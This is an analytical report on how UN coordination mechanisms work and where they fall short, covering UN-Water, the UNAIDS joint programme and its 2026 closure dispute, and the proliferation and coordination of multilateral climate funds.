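UN-Water cannot reassign tasks. At the time of Keen and Ratynska's review, four programmes operated under its name. Each had its own budget, donors and staff, and different agencies hosted them. The reviewers wanted UN-Water to have some authority over these programmes, or at least be able to hold them to account for overlapping work. The managers agreed to discuss the programmes' plans once a year and to draw up a strategy for aligning them, but the programmes were still free to disagree.

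The same weakness affected UN-Water's task forces. Some worked well, but people described others as talking shops. Keen and Ratynska heard that hiring consultants was often best, because they are responsible for delivering the agreed work, whereas agency staff report to their own agencies.

Duplication came up again in the next external review, in 2017–18, which asked UN-Water to map what every member and partner did and to highlight duplicated effort. UN-Water's *Management Response External Review 2018* describes the resulting inventory, which lists each organisation's main work on each water target. Such an inventory can show that two agencies are doing the same job. The response did not explain what would happen next, and UN-Water could not have made either agency stop.

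UN-Water also cannot reallocate its members' budgets or rule on their disputes. In 2009, unclear mandates in areas such as sanitation were still one of the main obstacles to coordination, even at the global level. Disagreements over mandates last until the agencies settle them or states intervene.

UN-Water's clearest shortfall has been in its work within countries. Every donor interviewed in 2009 expected it to have more influence there, and its managers promised to spend two years working out its role. In 2013 it produced briefs on 13 countries. In 2018 the second review recommended a country strategy and an assessment of whether the briefs had helped, and UN-Water promised to finish the strategy by early 2020. By March 2026 it had held four regional clinics with about 75 of the UN's resident coordinators. It was also offering seed money for up to ten countries and assessing how UN teams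 coordinated their water work.

The division of mandates is only one possible reason UN-Water spent seventeen years establishing a role. Donors wanted results in countries but gave it a budget that could barely support an office. Keen and Ratynska had suggested a permanent core team of four to six, but Steduto and colleagues kept two technical advisers and proposed one additional post. They cited the financial situation and also wanted to signal that UN-Water was "not a new organization". UN-Water has never had both the money and the responsibility for work in countries, so its record cannot show whether coordination there would fail even with proper funding.

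UN-Water did carry out some reforms. It moved its trust fund from FAO, one of its members, to the UN's project services office, a non-member. It also set up a Joint Steering Group to manage the fund and gave its task forces time limits. None of these changes required an agency to give up a mandate.

### Comparison with UN-Energy and the Environment Management Group

Schubert and Gupta compared UN-Water with two similar bodies to find out which features help a coordination mechanism. UN-Energy began work in 2004. No UN agency covers energy as a whole, partly because most states did not want to give an international body control over it. The Environment Management Group first met in 2001. Unlike UN-Energy, it has an obvious home in the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), whose head chairs it.

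The two researchers rated each body with a plus, a minus or a mixed mark, based on the bodies' own documents, existing evaluations and confidential interviews conducted for Schubert's master's thesis. The table shows some of their ratings, with membership figures from around 2012.

| | UN-Water | UN-Energy | Environment Management Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 30 | 20 | 46 |
| Chair | Rotated among members | Rotated among members | Head of UNEP |
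| Overview of existing work | + | + | + |
| Promoting coherence | +/− | +/− | + |
| Promoting joint programmes | +/− | +/− | +/− |
| Working out a UN-wide position | + | − | +/− |
| Coherent support to states | +/− | + | − |
| Making the UN's work visible | + | − | − |
| Links to policy processes | − | − | +/− |
| Authority over members | − | − | − |
| Staff and core funding | − | − | − |

UN-Water did best at forming a common position and making the UN's work visible. All three bodies could describe what their members were doing, but none scored better than a minus for authority, staff or core funding.

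Schubert and Gupta offered three conclusions as hypotheses for further testing. A mechanism may coordinate better if it is attached to a body with a clear mandate for the subject, if its outputs feed into formal decisions, and if it has formal relations with organisations outside the UN. UN-Water did poorly on the second point. Its policy briefs did not respond to any formal request or feed into any particular negotiation, so the researchers likened them to "free-floating advice". The Environment Management Group, by contrast, responded to decisions made at UNEP.

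Three cases are too few to separate the effects of these features from those of other differences between water, energy and the environment. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they may not be fully independent of the 2009 review because they drew on existing evaluations. Schubert and Gupta warned against simply copying the environment group, since a mechanism attached to one agency may serve the interests of a few organisations.

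### Would a water agency do better?

Some donors and partners told Keen and Ratynska that a water agency might have more influence. The member agencies said there was no support for one and that creating it would halt their progress. The reviewers agreed with the members, and thought the critics mainly wanted UN-Water to do more of its existing job.

The members had an interest in opposing a new agency, because it could have taken tasks and donors from them, though their position is still defensible. An agency that took irrigation from FAO and drinking water from WHO would have to coordinate with both on food and health, so some of the overlap would move rather than disappear.

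More fundamentally, Schubert and Gupta argued that coordination bodies are easy to create because they cost little and threaten nobody, but that these same qualities leave them unable to steer their members. A forum may be enough when agencies already want compatible things, but settling a disagreement may require someone with authority or money.

UN-Water's defenders can reply that a more powerful body would have provoked the turf battles that UN-Water avoids. Keen and Ratynska counted its ability to maintain a consensus as part of its impact, and one person they consulted compared its leaders' work to "herding cats". Its membership has grown, which suggests that agencies find belonging useful, though it may only mean that membership requires little of them.

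States are also partly responsible for how little came of UN-Water's advice. They held no UN water conference between 1977 and 2023. Steduto and colleagues noted in 2010 that only one intergovernmental forum in the UN, the Commission on Sustainable Development, regularly discussed water and sanitation. For most of UN-Water's existence, even when the agencies agreed on a position, they had almost no intergovernmental forum where they could present it.

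### The strategy, the envoy and the Abu Dhabi conference

After the 2023 conference, the General Assembly asked for the first UN-wide strategy on water and sanitation, which the UN launched in July 2024. Its five parts cover leadership, support to countries, water's place in other negotiations, faster progress and joint review. UN-Water had to write the implementation plan but still depends on what agencies choose to give. When a training initiative under the strategy, with nine pilot countries, needed to grow, its managers could only invite members and partners to contribute money and expertise.

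The 2023 conference also led to the appointment of Retno Marsudi, a former foreign minister of Indonesia, as special envoy on water. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024) described her as newly appointed in November 2024. The 2018 review had recommended a similar post, but UN-Water had decided to seek visibility by other means for the time being. The envoy can press governments and agency heads to act but has no authority over them.

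The UN80 reforms may give UN-Water more work. A UN80 report on environmental governance recommends better-targeted coordination through UN-Water, UN-Energy and UN-Oceans, according to IISD's *UN80 Update Addresses Efforts to Reform Environmental Governance*. The report also describes the Environment Management Group as underused, which is hard to reconcile with Schubert and Gupta's idea that its link to UNEP made it more effective. At UN-Water's autumn 2025 meeting, several speakers cited UN-Water as an example of the collaboration UN80 calls for, while others worried that the reforms made its future work hard to plan.

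Progress towards the water goal has been slow. About 2.1 billion people lack safely managed drinking water and 3.4 billion lack safely managed sanitation, according to the Geneva Environment Network's *From Geneva to Abu Dhabi* (2026). These figures are not a fair measure of UN-Water, because it does not build infrastructure or control national budgets.

The third UN water conference, hosted by the United Arab Emirates and Senegal, was due to run in Abu Dhabi from 8 to 10 December 2026. On 7 December, *UN water talks seek momentum after climate summit divisions* (El Safty and Jessop, 2026) reported that international cooperation on water remained fragmented. The planned outcome is a summary by the conference's presidents, which does not require states to agree on new obligations.

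In November, states backed a proposal to hold the UN water conference every three years (Massoud and Al Mahmoud, 2026, *UN water summit to be held every three years*). The European Union wants to go further and set up an intergovernmental process on water after 2030 (EEAS, 2026, *EU Explanation of Position*). Either change would let UN-Water present its joint advice to governments regularly.

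## What did UNAIDS gain from having its own board and budget?

UNAIDS, the Joint United Nations Programme on HIV/AIDS, is a programme that several UN agencies own together, with its own secretariat. It also has its own governing board and a budget that the board can divide among the member agencies, neither of which UN-Water has ever had. Its record gives some idea of whether money and formal authority can achieve what UN-Water could not achieve by consensus.

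### Rivalry over the WHO programme

WHO set up a special programme on AIDS in 1987, and the General Assembly confirmed WHO's leading role later that year. The programme's first director, Jonathan Mann, raised money directly from donors and helped health ministries around the world draw up their first AIDS plans. He resigned in 1990 after clashing with WHO's director-general, Hiroshi Nakajima.

Other agencies were already running AIDS projects. HIV spread through sex, childbirth and shared needles, and it killed parents and workers, so UNICEF, UNFPA, UNESCO, the World Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) all had sound claims to act. Some of their staff thought WHO's approach was too medical, while WHO saw leading the response as its job. Governments had to deal with several UN bodies offering separate projects and advice, and donors found that they were funding agencies that competed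 with each other.

In 1993 the states that govern WHO asked for a study of a joint programme on AIDS. The Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) created one the following year through resolution 1994/24, according to UNAIDS's *Performance monitoring report*, and the joint programme replaced WHO's own in January 1996. Much of the pressure for the change came from donor governments, which could push for it in each agency because they also sat on the agencies' governing bodies.

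Several agencies, including WHO, then cut back their own AIDS work, partly because they expected UNAIDS to take it on. This resembles the volunteer's dilemma, in which each party leaves a job to another, but here the agencies left the work to a new body meant to coordinate programmes rather than run them. WHO rebuilt its HIV work in the early 2000s, when it campaigned to get three million people onto treatment by 2005.

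### How the joint programme works

The member agencies are called cosponsors. The first six were WHO, UNICEF, UNFPA, UNESCO, UNDP and the World Bank. The drugs and crime office UNODC, the ILO, the World Food Programme, the refugee agency UNHCR and UN Women joined later, bringing the total to eleven. Each keeps its own mandate, governing body and HIV staff. A secretariat headquartered in Geneva coordinates their work, collects data on the epidemic and speaks for the programme. The UN Secretary-General appoints its executive director.

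The Programme Coordinating Board has 22 voting member states. The cosponsors and five non-governmental organisations (NGOs) also have seats and take part in debates, but they cannot vote. ECOSOC set the terms for the NGO seats in 1995. Since then, those seats have given people living with HIV a formal place on a UN governing body, which is rare.

The NGO seats seem to carry some influence. In December 2025 the board adopted wording on the role of communities that closely followed the NGOs' own proposal, according to the UNAIDS PCB NGO Delegation's *PCB Summary Bulletin* (2026). The board also called for legal reforms to let community groups deliver services, after rejecting similar language a year earlier. The delegation is reporting its own success, but the board normally decides by consensus, so a persuasive member can influence decisions even without a vote.

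UNAIDS began without a detailed division of labour. In 2005 a task team of donors, governments and agencies recommended one, to stop UN bodies from offering countries the same technical help. The cosponsors agreed on a list of tasks with a lead agency for each, and revised it in 2010 and 2018. For example, WHO leads on testing and treatment, UNODC on HIV among people who inject drugs and in prisons, and the ILO on workplaces. A government that wants help can go to the lead agency, which is supposed to bring in the other cosponsors but cannot order them to supply staff or stop a project.

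The last part of the design is the unified budget, called the Unified Budget, Results and Accountability Framework since 2012. Donors give money to the joint programme, and the board decides how much goes to the secretariat and how much to the cosponsors. The framework links spending to a list of expected results, and every cosponsor must report on its contribution to them. It also covers money that cosponsors raise themselves for HIV work, but the board cannot redirect that money.

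In the mid-2010s the board planned to spend about $242 million a year. In 2016 contributions fell well short of that, the cosponsors' share dropped by about half, and several cut HIV staff instead of paying them from other funds. From 2018 each of the eleven cosponsors was due a flat $2 million a year, or $22 million in total. Another $22 million went into "country envelopes", which the agencies in each country had to plan together. The flat payments avoided an annual fight over shares, but an agency received the same amount whether or not it cooperated. The envelopes rewarded joint work more directly, though each country's portion was small.

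### What the evaluators found

The first independent evaluation, completed in 2002, found that UNAIDS had done better at winning political attention worldwide than at getting agencies to work together within countries. Reviewers reached much the same conclusion about UN-Water in 2009, although UNAIDS had far more money and many more staff in countries.

The board commissioned a second evaluation, covering 2002 to 2008, from Derek Poate and fellow consultants, who visited 12 countries and drew on interviews and documents. By then the UN had set up joint teams on AIDS in many countries. The evaluators found that agencies were communicating better but still answered to their own headquarters. They also found that the unified budget gave cosponsors little incentive to perform, because their shares did not depend much on results. The board responded by replacing the old budget with the results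 framework.

The division of labour was easiest to follow where a task matched one agency's expertise. No other agency seriously competed with WHO to write treatment guidelines, or with UNODC for access to prisons. It was harder to apply to HIV prevention among young people, where UNICEF, UNFPA and UNESCO all had a claim and could find donors. Even when a lead agency was named, the others kept their mandates and their reasons to raise funds under their own names.

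This is roughly what the turf-war model of Herrera and colleagues implies. The unified budget meant that cosponsors shared some of the reward for HIV work, but most of their HIV spending came from other sources. An agency could do its share of the joint plan and still keep its most attractive projects for its own donors. A larger shared budget might have changed this, but donors never funded one for long enough to tell.

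The Joint Inspection Unit, the UN system's external oversight body, reviewed UNAIDS's management in 2019, shortly after a scandal over harassment of staff. Its inspectors were more concerned with accountability than with duplication. They found that the board had no clearly defined role in overseeing the executive director, and recommended an independent oversight committee and term limits for the director. A programme shared by eleven agencies can be hard to supervise. UNAIDS now has this committee, and managers brief it on the programme's finances.

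The most recent evaluations, from 2025, examined UNAIDS's role in the UN's country plans and its HIV advisers and offices that cover several countries. According to the UNAIDS PCB NGO Delegation, the evaluators found UNAIDS well integrated into the UN system but held back by fragmented governance and variable funding. They advised it to focus on advocacy and on bringing others together. The evaluation office had completed only six of its nine planned evaluations, and it merged two others into a continuing study because budgets were tight.

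Taken together, the evaluations indicate that the joint programme gave agencies a common strategy and shared data, and made it clearer whom a government should ask for help. It did much less to change how the agencies raised money. This evidence depends heavily on interviews and documents, and no evaluator could observe what the same agencies would have done without UNAIDS.

### How the Global Fund and PEPFAR changed the balance

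When UNAIDS began work, the UN was at the centre of international action on AIDS. That changed when two much larger funders arrived. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria opened in 2002 as an independent body outside the UN. In 2003 the United States announced PEPFAR, its own programme for AIDS abroad, which planned to spend $15 billion over five years. Its average of $3 billion a year was more than twelve times UNAIDS's later planned budget of $242 million.

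UNAIDS could not control these funders' money, so it tried to get them to agree on principles. In 2004 donors endorsed the "Three Ones": each country should have one AIDS plan, one national coordinating authority and one system for monitoring results. The Global Fund nevertheless required countries to form committees to prepare its grant applications, and PEPFAR set its own targets and reporting rules. A health ministry could therefore work with a well-coordinated UN team and still spend much of its time meeting the requirements of the Global Fund and PEPFAR.

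The UN also took on more work as a result of the new money. UNAIDS staff helped countries apply for Global Fund grants and supplied figures that both funders used in their planning. UNDP managed Global Fund grants in some countries where local institutions could not. UNAIDS's influence came to depend largely on its data and its ability to bring people together, so it relied on others to act on its advice.

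### Coordination and the epidemic

UNAIDS's leaders often point to the decline of the epidemic. In *ECOSOC Report*, executive director Winnie Byanyima (2025) told the UN Economic and Social Council that about 1.3 million people acquired HIV in 2024 and 630,000 died of AIDS-related causes. These figures were 61% and 70% below their peaks, implying peaks of about 3.3 million infections and 2.1 million deaths a year.

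The fall in HIV infections and deaths is a great public health success, but it is weak evidence for the joint programme's design. New infections peaked in the mid-1990s, about when UNAIDS opened, so they began to fall before it could have had much effect. Deaths peaked in the mid-2000s, then fell as drug prices dropped and the Global Fund and PEPFAR paid for treatment on a large scale. Bendavid, Holmes and colleagues found in *HIV Development Assistance and Adult Mortality in Africa* (2012) that after PEPFAR began, adults in its focus countries had lower odds of dying than adults in other African countries. UNAIDS worked in both groups of countries, so its presence does not explain the difference.

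It would be just as unsafe to blame UNAIDS for the world's missed HIV targets. States had aimed to bring new infections below 370,000 a year and deaths below 250,000 by 2025, and the United Nations (2026) reported that the world had missed both targets. In 2024, new infections were about 3.5 times the target and deaths about 2.5 times. But UNAIDS does not run clinics, and it cannot make governments pay for drugs or change their laws. Byanyima also reported that more countries were criminalising the groups at greatest risk of HIV, such as gay men and people who use drugs. Several UN bodies are entitled to oppose such laws and do so. The states that pass these laws are mainly responsible for them, and a better division of labour among agencies would not solve the problem.

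A fairer test of the design is whether it got necessary work done that no single cosponsor would have paid for. The best example is UNAIDS's data. The secretariat helps countries estimate infections, deaths and spending in a comparable way, then checks the results. *Terms of Reference Working Group on the further transition and integration* (2026), by the bureau that prepares the UNAIDS board's business, describes some of the methods for checking epidemiological and financial figures as unique to UNAIDS. Competing agencies might be expected to neglect such dull, continuous work. It has survived because one office has the responsibility and the budget for it.

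### The funding crisis

The board had begun to rethink UNAIDS before the programme's finances collapsed. In December 2023 it asked for a new operating model, and Byanyima and the head of the ILO convened a panel to work on recommendations. Then, in January 2025, the United States, the largest donor to UNAIDS and to HIV programmes abroad, froze most of its foreign aid. Other governments were also reducing aid.

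In June 2025 the board approved a two-phase transformation. In the first phase, UNAIDS would rapidly cut its secretariat staff by more than half and its presence from 84 countries to 54, a spokeswoman told DevelopmentAid for *UNAIDS’ future in doubt as UN and agency diverge on closure plans*. *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation* (Cullinan, 2026) reported that staff fell from 608 to 294, with only 19 still in Geneva. About two-thirds were in sub-Saharan Africa. The secretariat's 2026 budget was $85.1 million, of which 55% went on staff.

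The number of lead cosponsors also fell from eleven to six. UNDP, UNFPA, UNHCR, UNICEF, UNODC and WHO kept the leading role, while the ILO, UNESCO, UN Women, WFP and the World Bank became "affiliates". With fewer agencies responsible, each should find it harder to wait for the others to act. But the change puts school-based and workplace programmes at more risk, because the agencies best placed to run them now have a lesser role.

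The second phase was to be slower, with a review by June 2027 before the board decided how to move UNAIDS further into the wider UN system. Devex's *UNAIDS faces uncertain future amid UN reform push* described a possible end to the programme in 2030, the year by which states have promised to end AIDS as a public health threat. ECOSOC took note of the board's decisions in July 2025.

Two months later Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a much faster timetable as part of his UN80 reforms. He wanted to close UNAIDS by the end of 2026 and move its staff and expertise into other UN bodies in 2027. In a UNAIDS statement (2025), the board's bureau replied that the UN80 proposals were not binding, that governing bodies would decide, and that the UN80 report did not reflect the recent decisions of the board and ECOSOC. In October the full board reaffirmed its own plan.

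### The case for closure and the case against

The Secretary-General mainly argued that the UN could keep its HIV work without a separate programme to coordinate it. Money was short, and the cosponsors, which have offices in more than 130 countries, already had most of the technical expertise. Deputy Secretary-General Amina Mohammed told the board that the intention was to "preserve and strengthen the UN's HIV response" and to root it more firmly in countries, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

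An older argument supports her. In *The writing is on the wall for UNAIDS* (2008), Roger England, a health policy consultant, called for UNAIDS to close. He thought that treating HIV as exceptional took money and staff away from general health services. Most diseases have no joint programme, and the case for handling HIV separately weakens as treatment turns it into a chronic condition. On this view, UNAIDS was an appropriate response to an emergency but should not become permanent.

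UNAIDS's defenders mostly accepted that it had to change, but objected to the speed. The NGO delegation told Mohammed that a rushed closure could reverse progress against HIV and weaken accountability and community involvement. At the December 2025 board meeting, the delegation's members held up signs, including one that read "2026 is too soon". In IDPC's *With the HIV response in crisis, UNAIDS must not be sunset* (2025), the delegation pointed out that it gives affected communities formal representation on the board. These communities would have no guarantee of an equivalent seat at WHO or UNDP.

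The timing of the proposed closure also mattered for practical reasons. In National Herald's *Global alarm as UN proposes shutting UNAids by end of 2026*, Angeli Achrekar, UNAIDS's deputy executive director, said the programme had been helping countries cope with the sudden loss of donor support and track its effects. UNAIDS had also been working with governments on plans to pay for more of their own HIV services. By December 2025, 25 countries had finished or nearly finished the first part of this work, and the cuts had forced UNAIDS to fold the second part, which included costs, into broader health plans.

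Both camps had interests at stake, since Guterres needed savings and visible results from UN80, while UNAIDS's staff and the NGO delegation stood to lose their jobs or seats. The defenders' argument about neglected tasks is still stronger, at least if the closure happens within months. Other agencies could take over treatment guidelines or prison programmes fairly easily because they already do most of that work. No agency is an obvious choice to take over the secretariat's data work or its criticism of governments, and the experience of 2016 suggests that agencies may not pay for HIV staff once the joint funding ends. A slower transfer could reduce this risk if each task were assigned a new owner and the transfer came with funding.

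Closure would also have required many separate decisions. The April 2026 plan in the United Nations' *UN80 Initiative Progress and Next Steps* (2026) still gave closure as the objective. The board would report in October and ECOSOC would decide in November. The specialized agencies among the cosponsors would then be invited to make their own decisions about taking part. The Secretary-General could propose that WHO or UNESCO absorb some of UNAIDS's work, but he could not require their members to fund it.

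### The board's decision of October 2026

To prepare its answer, the board set up a working group of twelve members and two co-facilitators from governments, civil society and the UN. They served unpaid as individual experts. They had to work out which tasks should stay together and which could move elsewhere, without duplication or gaps, and to base the plan on realistic funding. An interim report in the summer considered a smaller secretariat, a hub inside another UN body and a merger, and rejected closure by the end of 2026.

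The board unanimously rejected the Secretary-General's timetable at a special session on 26 October 2026. UNAIDS will keep its mandate and a small secretariat, or "hub", responsible for leadership and advocacy, convening and coordination, data and accountability, and support for communities. The cosponsors will take over more of the technical work. A task team from the secretariat, the cosponsors and the communities is to write a fully costed plan, and countries will make the change at different speeds.

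The outcome was closer to a compromise than Byanyima suggested when she told the board, "You have rejected the sunsetting of UNAIDS." Guterres did not get his closure date, but UNAIDS had already lost half of its staff, and much of its technical work is now due to move to the agencies, as he had wanted. The board preserved a single office responsible for the tasks that no cosponsor clearly owns, and a governing body that includes affected people.

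UNAIDS's board gave states, donors and activists a place to defend the programme, and the Secretary-General could not easily bypass it. Its founders may not have foreseen this benefit. UN-Water has no similar body. Such a board could also keep a joint programme alive after it has stopped being useful, because the people best placed to defend it are often those who benefit from it.

Its budget has proved much less secure. Most of UNAIDS's money comes from voluntary contributions, so the board could approve a plan but could not make governments pay for it. By June 2026, according to its oversight committee's report (UNAIDS, 2026), managers had cut spending under the unified budget to match expected income, and the programme was relying more on earmarked funds. If that continues, the board will have less money to divide and donors will have more say over what each agency does, which would weaken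 the main tool that set UNAIDS apart from a coordination committee.

The dispute is not quite over. The board asked its chair, Dutch ambassador Erica Schouten, to convey its decisions to ECOSOC, but ECOSOC does not appear to have made a decision by early December. According to UNAIDS (2026), health ministers from southern Africa warned on 13 November that disruptive reform could still jeopardise the 2030 goal. Byanyima leaves on 31 December, and the Secretary-General will have to appoint at least an interim successor to manage the change. The board's next regular meeting is due in December.

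## Why have climate funds multiplied, and has coordination reduced the cost?

UNAIDS brought several agencies' HIV work under one board, but in climate finance, governments kept adding funds, each with its own board, budget and rules. Climate finance is money, mostly from richer countries, to help poorer ones cut their greenhouse gas emissions (mitigation) or cope with a changing climate (adaptation). *The politics of climate finance coordination* (Lundsgaarde, Adams and colleagues, 2021) reports that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has counted more than 90 funds devoted to climate finance. The history of five of them helps explain why there are so many.

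### Five funds, from 1991 to 2022

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) was the first of these funds. The World Bank opened it as a pilot in 1991, after France and Germany pushed for it. The GEF pays the extra cost of making a project good for the global environment, such as the difference in cost between a wind farm and a cheaper coal plant. Developing countries complained that donors and the Bank controlled the pilot, so in 1994 governments gave the GEF its own council. It now serves five environmental treaties, including the 1992 UN climate convention, whose members meet every year at a conference known as the COP.

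Developing countries were the main supporters of the Adaptation Fund, which the convention's members agreed to create in 2001. Most climate money was going to mitigation, and the new fund was to help countries cope with droughts, floods and rising seas. A 2% levy on certain carbon credits gave it some income that did not depend on donors. It also pioneered "direct access", in which a national body that passes the fund's checks (called accreditation) can run projects itself instead of relying on an international agency.

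The World Bank proposed the Climate Investment Funds (CIF) in 2008, with Britain, the United States and Japan as leading backers. The CIF consists of a Clean Technology Fund and a Strategic Climate Fund, which covers forests, climate resilience and renewable energy in poor countries. The CIF was meant to finance large projects while states were still negotiating a new climate agreement.

Developing countries still wanted the main climate fund under the convention. In 2010 they got the Green Climate Fund (GCF), which was to handle a large part of the $100 billion a year that rich countries had promised to provide by 2020. The GCF became fully operational in 2015.

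The Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage is the newest of the five. Small island states had asked since 1991 for help with harm that adaptation cannot prevent, such as the loss of land to the sea. Rich countries resisted, partly because they feared legal liability, but agreed to a fund in 2022.

| Fund | Agreed | Who governs it | Under the climate convention? | Who carries out its projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
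| Global Environment Facility | 1991 | Council of 32, half from developing countries | Yes | 18 agencies, including UN bodies and development banks |
| Adaptation Fund | 2001 | Board of 16, most from developing countries | Yes | Accredited national, regional and international bodies |
| Climate Investment Funds | 2008 | Two committees, each with eight donor and eight recipient countries | No | Six development banks |
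| Green Climate Fund | 2010 | Board of 24, half from developing countries | Yes | 158 accredited bodies by October 2025 |
| Loss and damage fund | 2022 | Board of 26, 14 from developing countries | Yes | Governments directly, and bodies that other funds have accredited |

### Why the World Bank and the UN each got their own funds

Votes at the World Bank depend largely on how much capital a country has put in, which favours donors. Donors also trusted the Bank's financial controls and liked being able to combine their grants with its loans. Most developing countries preferred the climate convention because it gives every country an equal say and the COP gives the funds guidance each year.

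The Bretton Woods Project's *Conflict of interest* (2011) reports that developing countries and campaigners warned against the World Bank's influence over the Green Climate Fund while governments were designing it. The Bank became the fund's trustee anyway, a limited role in which it holds the money and pays it out on the board's instructions. The same disagreement arose over the loss and damage fund. Rich countries wanted the Bank to host it, many developing countries did not, and they settled on a four-year trial with conditions.

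The two camps partly overlapped. Many developing countries liked the CIF, and according to figures from Lundsgaarde and colleagues, 13 of its 14 donors were also among the GCF's 15 largest. The two funds should therefore fit well with Gehring and Faude's theory that states belonging to two institutions will push those institutions to divide the work.

The funds specialised to some extent. From 2008 to 2018, energy took about 70% of the commitments of the Climate Investment Funds (CIF) and 45% of those of the Green Climate Fund (GCF), while small island states received 6% of the CIF's and 15% of the GCF's. But both funds still worked in every region and offered similar mixes of grants and loans. Lundsgaarde and colleagues point out that different units within a donor government often oversee the two funds, so nobody gives them consistent instructions. Recipient governments are similarly divided,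 since development banks usually deal with finance ministries and UN bodies with environment ministries. The theory treats each state as a single actor, which may be why it only partly explains this case.

Creating a new fund also let governments avoid settling their dispute over the existing host. Those who disliked that host got another one, and the old fund's supporters lost nothing, at least formally. States could then forum shop, contributing to whichever fund suited them.

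### The sunset clause of the Climate Investment Funds

Governments once tried to prevent this accumulation. The Climate Investment Funds' *Governance Framework for the Clean Technology Fund* (2008) called the fund an "interim measure" and included a sunset clause requiring it to take steps to close "once a new financial architecture is effective". The Bank had to stop accepting new contributions once the agreement setting up that architecture took effect, and the fund's committee would choose the date for its last grants and loans. Another paragraph allowed the fund to continue if the outcome of the UN negotiations indicated that it should. The Strategic Climate Fund had the same sunset clause.

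The new architecture was widely understood to mean the GCF. On an ordinary reading, the clause should have applied by about 2015, when the GCF became operational. But nobody had defined "financial architecture" or "effective", as the Climate Investment Funds' *Future Directions of the Strategic Climate Fund* (2019) acknowledged, so the committees had to decide when the condition was met.

The Climate Investment Funds' committees repeatedly postponed deciding whether to apply the clause, according to the Funds' *Decision Texts of Previous Discussed Strategic Papers* (2019). In 2012 they agreed to monitor the GCF's progress. In 2014 they gave themselves two more years, and in 2016 they set June 2019 as the date for a decision. That month, the Strategic Climate Fund's committee had no consensus either to apply the clause or to remove it, so it postponed the discussion indefinitely (Climate Investment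 Funds, *Summary of the Co-Chairs*, 2019). The Clean Technology Fund's committee did the same.

The voting rules favoured keeping the funds open. Both committees worked by consensus, and a proposal without consensus was postponed or withdrawn, so the funds continued unless members agreed to close them. A clause closing them on a fixed date unless members agreed to renew them would have left their supporters to secure agreement.

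The recipients also wanted the funds to stay. Ministers from 47 countries signed a statement asking for adequate resources for the CIF, and recipient members of the Strategic Climate Fund's committee wanted to delete the clause. As at UNAIDS, the board responsible for deciding on closure included the programme's own beneficiaries.

They also argued that the GCF had not replaced what the CIF did. In 2014 and 2015 the CIF had invited 25 more countries to draw up investment plans. It didn't have enough money to fund the plans, so it urged the countries to try the GCF. The CIF gave countries grants to prepare projects and set money aside for them in advance, whereas the GCF expected projects to be well prepared already and to have guaranteed money from a development bank. By May 2019 only the World Bank was seeking GCF money for any of the projects in these plans. It wanted $155 million for five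 of them, about 8% of the roughly $1.9 billion that the unfunded plans needed. The CIF staff who wrote this analysis had jobs at stake, but they had carried out the underlying review with the GCF's secretariat and the development banks.

Critics feared that the two funds would compete for donors. The Bretton Woods Project's *Climate Investment Funds quietly postpone decision on how to implement ‘sunset clause’* (2019) reported that France and Sweden had abstained, and quoted Liane Schalatek, a civil society observer at the GCF, who thought new money for the CIF would probably come at the GCF's expense. Pledges to the GCF rose from $9.3 billion in its first round to about $10 billion for 2020–2023, according to Climate Funds Update (2026), a site that tracks these funds. Nobody can tell whether they would have been higher without the CIF.

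The clause has since lost its original purpose. Under the framework that the Climate Investment Funds (2025) adopted for the Clean Technology Fund, the committee "may decide to conclude the operations", with no reference to the UN negotiations. The fund can now also raise money through bonds, and the committee is to review the fund's work every five years.

### What the overlap costs

The most visible cost is administration. *Concessional Climate Finance* (Lee, Landers and Matthews 2023), a study for the Center for Global Development, examined the twelve climate funds for which the World Bank is trustee. They provided about $3.9 billion a year and spent about $300 million a year on administration. Even if merging the funds halved their administrative spending, it would free only about $150 million a year, or less than 4% of what they provide. The real saving would probably be smaller, because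 administrative spending includes fees to the agencies that run projects, and a merged fund would still need those agencies.

Lee and colleagues focused on the GEF, the CIF and the GCF. Up to 2021, the GCF had paid out only 26% of the money it had committed, compared with 90% for the GEF's main fund. This is partly because the GCF is younger and had made more than half of its commitments since 2020. The gap may take time to close, because the GCF currently plans to approve $2.7–3 billion of projects a year but pay out only about $1.1 billion.

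More seriously, nobody could tell which fund gave the best value. The funds measured results differently, and many projects did not report any. Of 98 CIF projects with targets for cutting emissions, only 43% had reported what they achieved. Lee and colleagues found little sign that donors looked closely at performance. They recommended merging funds with complementary mandates and creating no more small ones, though by then governments had already agreed to create the loss and damage fund.

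Recipients bear costs that do not appear in the funds' accounts. A country that wants money from several funds has to learn each one's application forms, safeguards and reporting rules, often with only a few officials available. At the Green Climate Fund (GCF), executive director Mafalda Duarte set out to cut the review of a project proposal from about two years to nine months. A body that wants direct access must also be accredited before it can submit a proposal.

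*Complementarity and coherence among climate funds*, written by Gallagher, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) for the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), focused on these burdens in the least developed countries and small island states. It found that accreditation suited large, well-staffed institutions better than the public bodies of small states. By January 2026, 60 of the 76 eligible countries, the group that direct access should help most, had no national direct-access project from either the Adaptation Fund or the GCF.

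Not all of this is due to overlap. A small ministry might fail the GCF's financial checks even if there were no other fund. Overlap adds to the problem when the ministry has to prove much the same thing to two funds, or chooses one and gives up on the other.

### Coordination between the CIF and the GCF

Skovgaard, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *Multilateral climate finance coordination*, studied coordination between the CIF and the GCF globally and in Kenya and Zambia, and concluded that it had not achieved its objectives. The CIF saw climate finance as part of ordinary development work, while the GCF saw it as a separate field. Officials treated coordination as a technical exercise and did not debate this difference. Each fund then worked mainly with organisations that already shared its preferences, which reinforced the divide.

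In Kenya the National Treasury is the contact point for both funds, and the environment ministry leads on coordinating climate activities. Zambia gave the job to its planning ministry. Lundsgaarde and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, report that international bodies disagreed over who should lead in Zambia. The CIF's climate resilience programme argued for the finance and planning ministries, while the UN Development Programme favoured technical departments, including what is now the lands ministry.

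Kenya had a single contact point and coordination still fell short, which suggests that having one is not enough. Two countries are too few to tell how common this problem is, but it could arise wherever the funds have different allies within a government.

### What the declaration of December 2023 changed

Since at least 2014, the climate convention's members have asked the funds to coordinate, calling this "complementarity and coherence". The early requests were vague, but in 2023 the COP told the GCF that coordination should improve access to money and lower transaction costs. A year later it added that coordination must not restrict access, because countries had begun to worry that it would create new hurdles.

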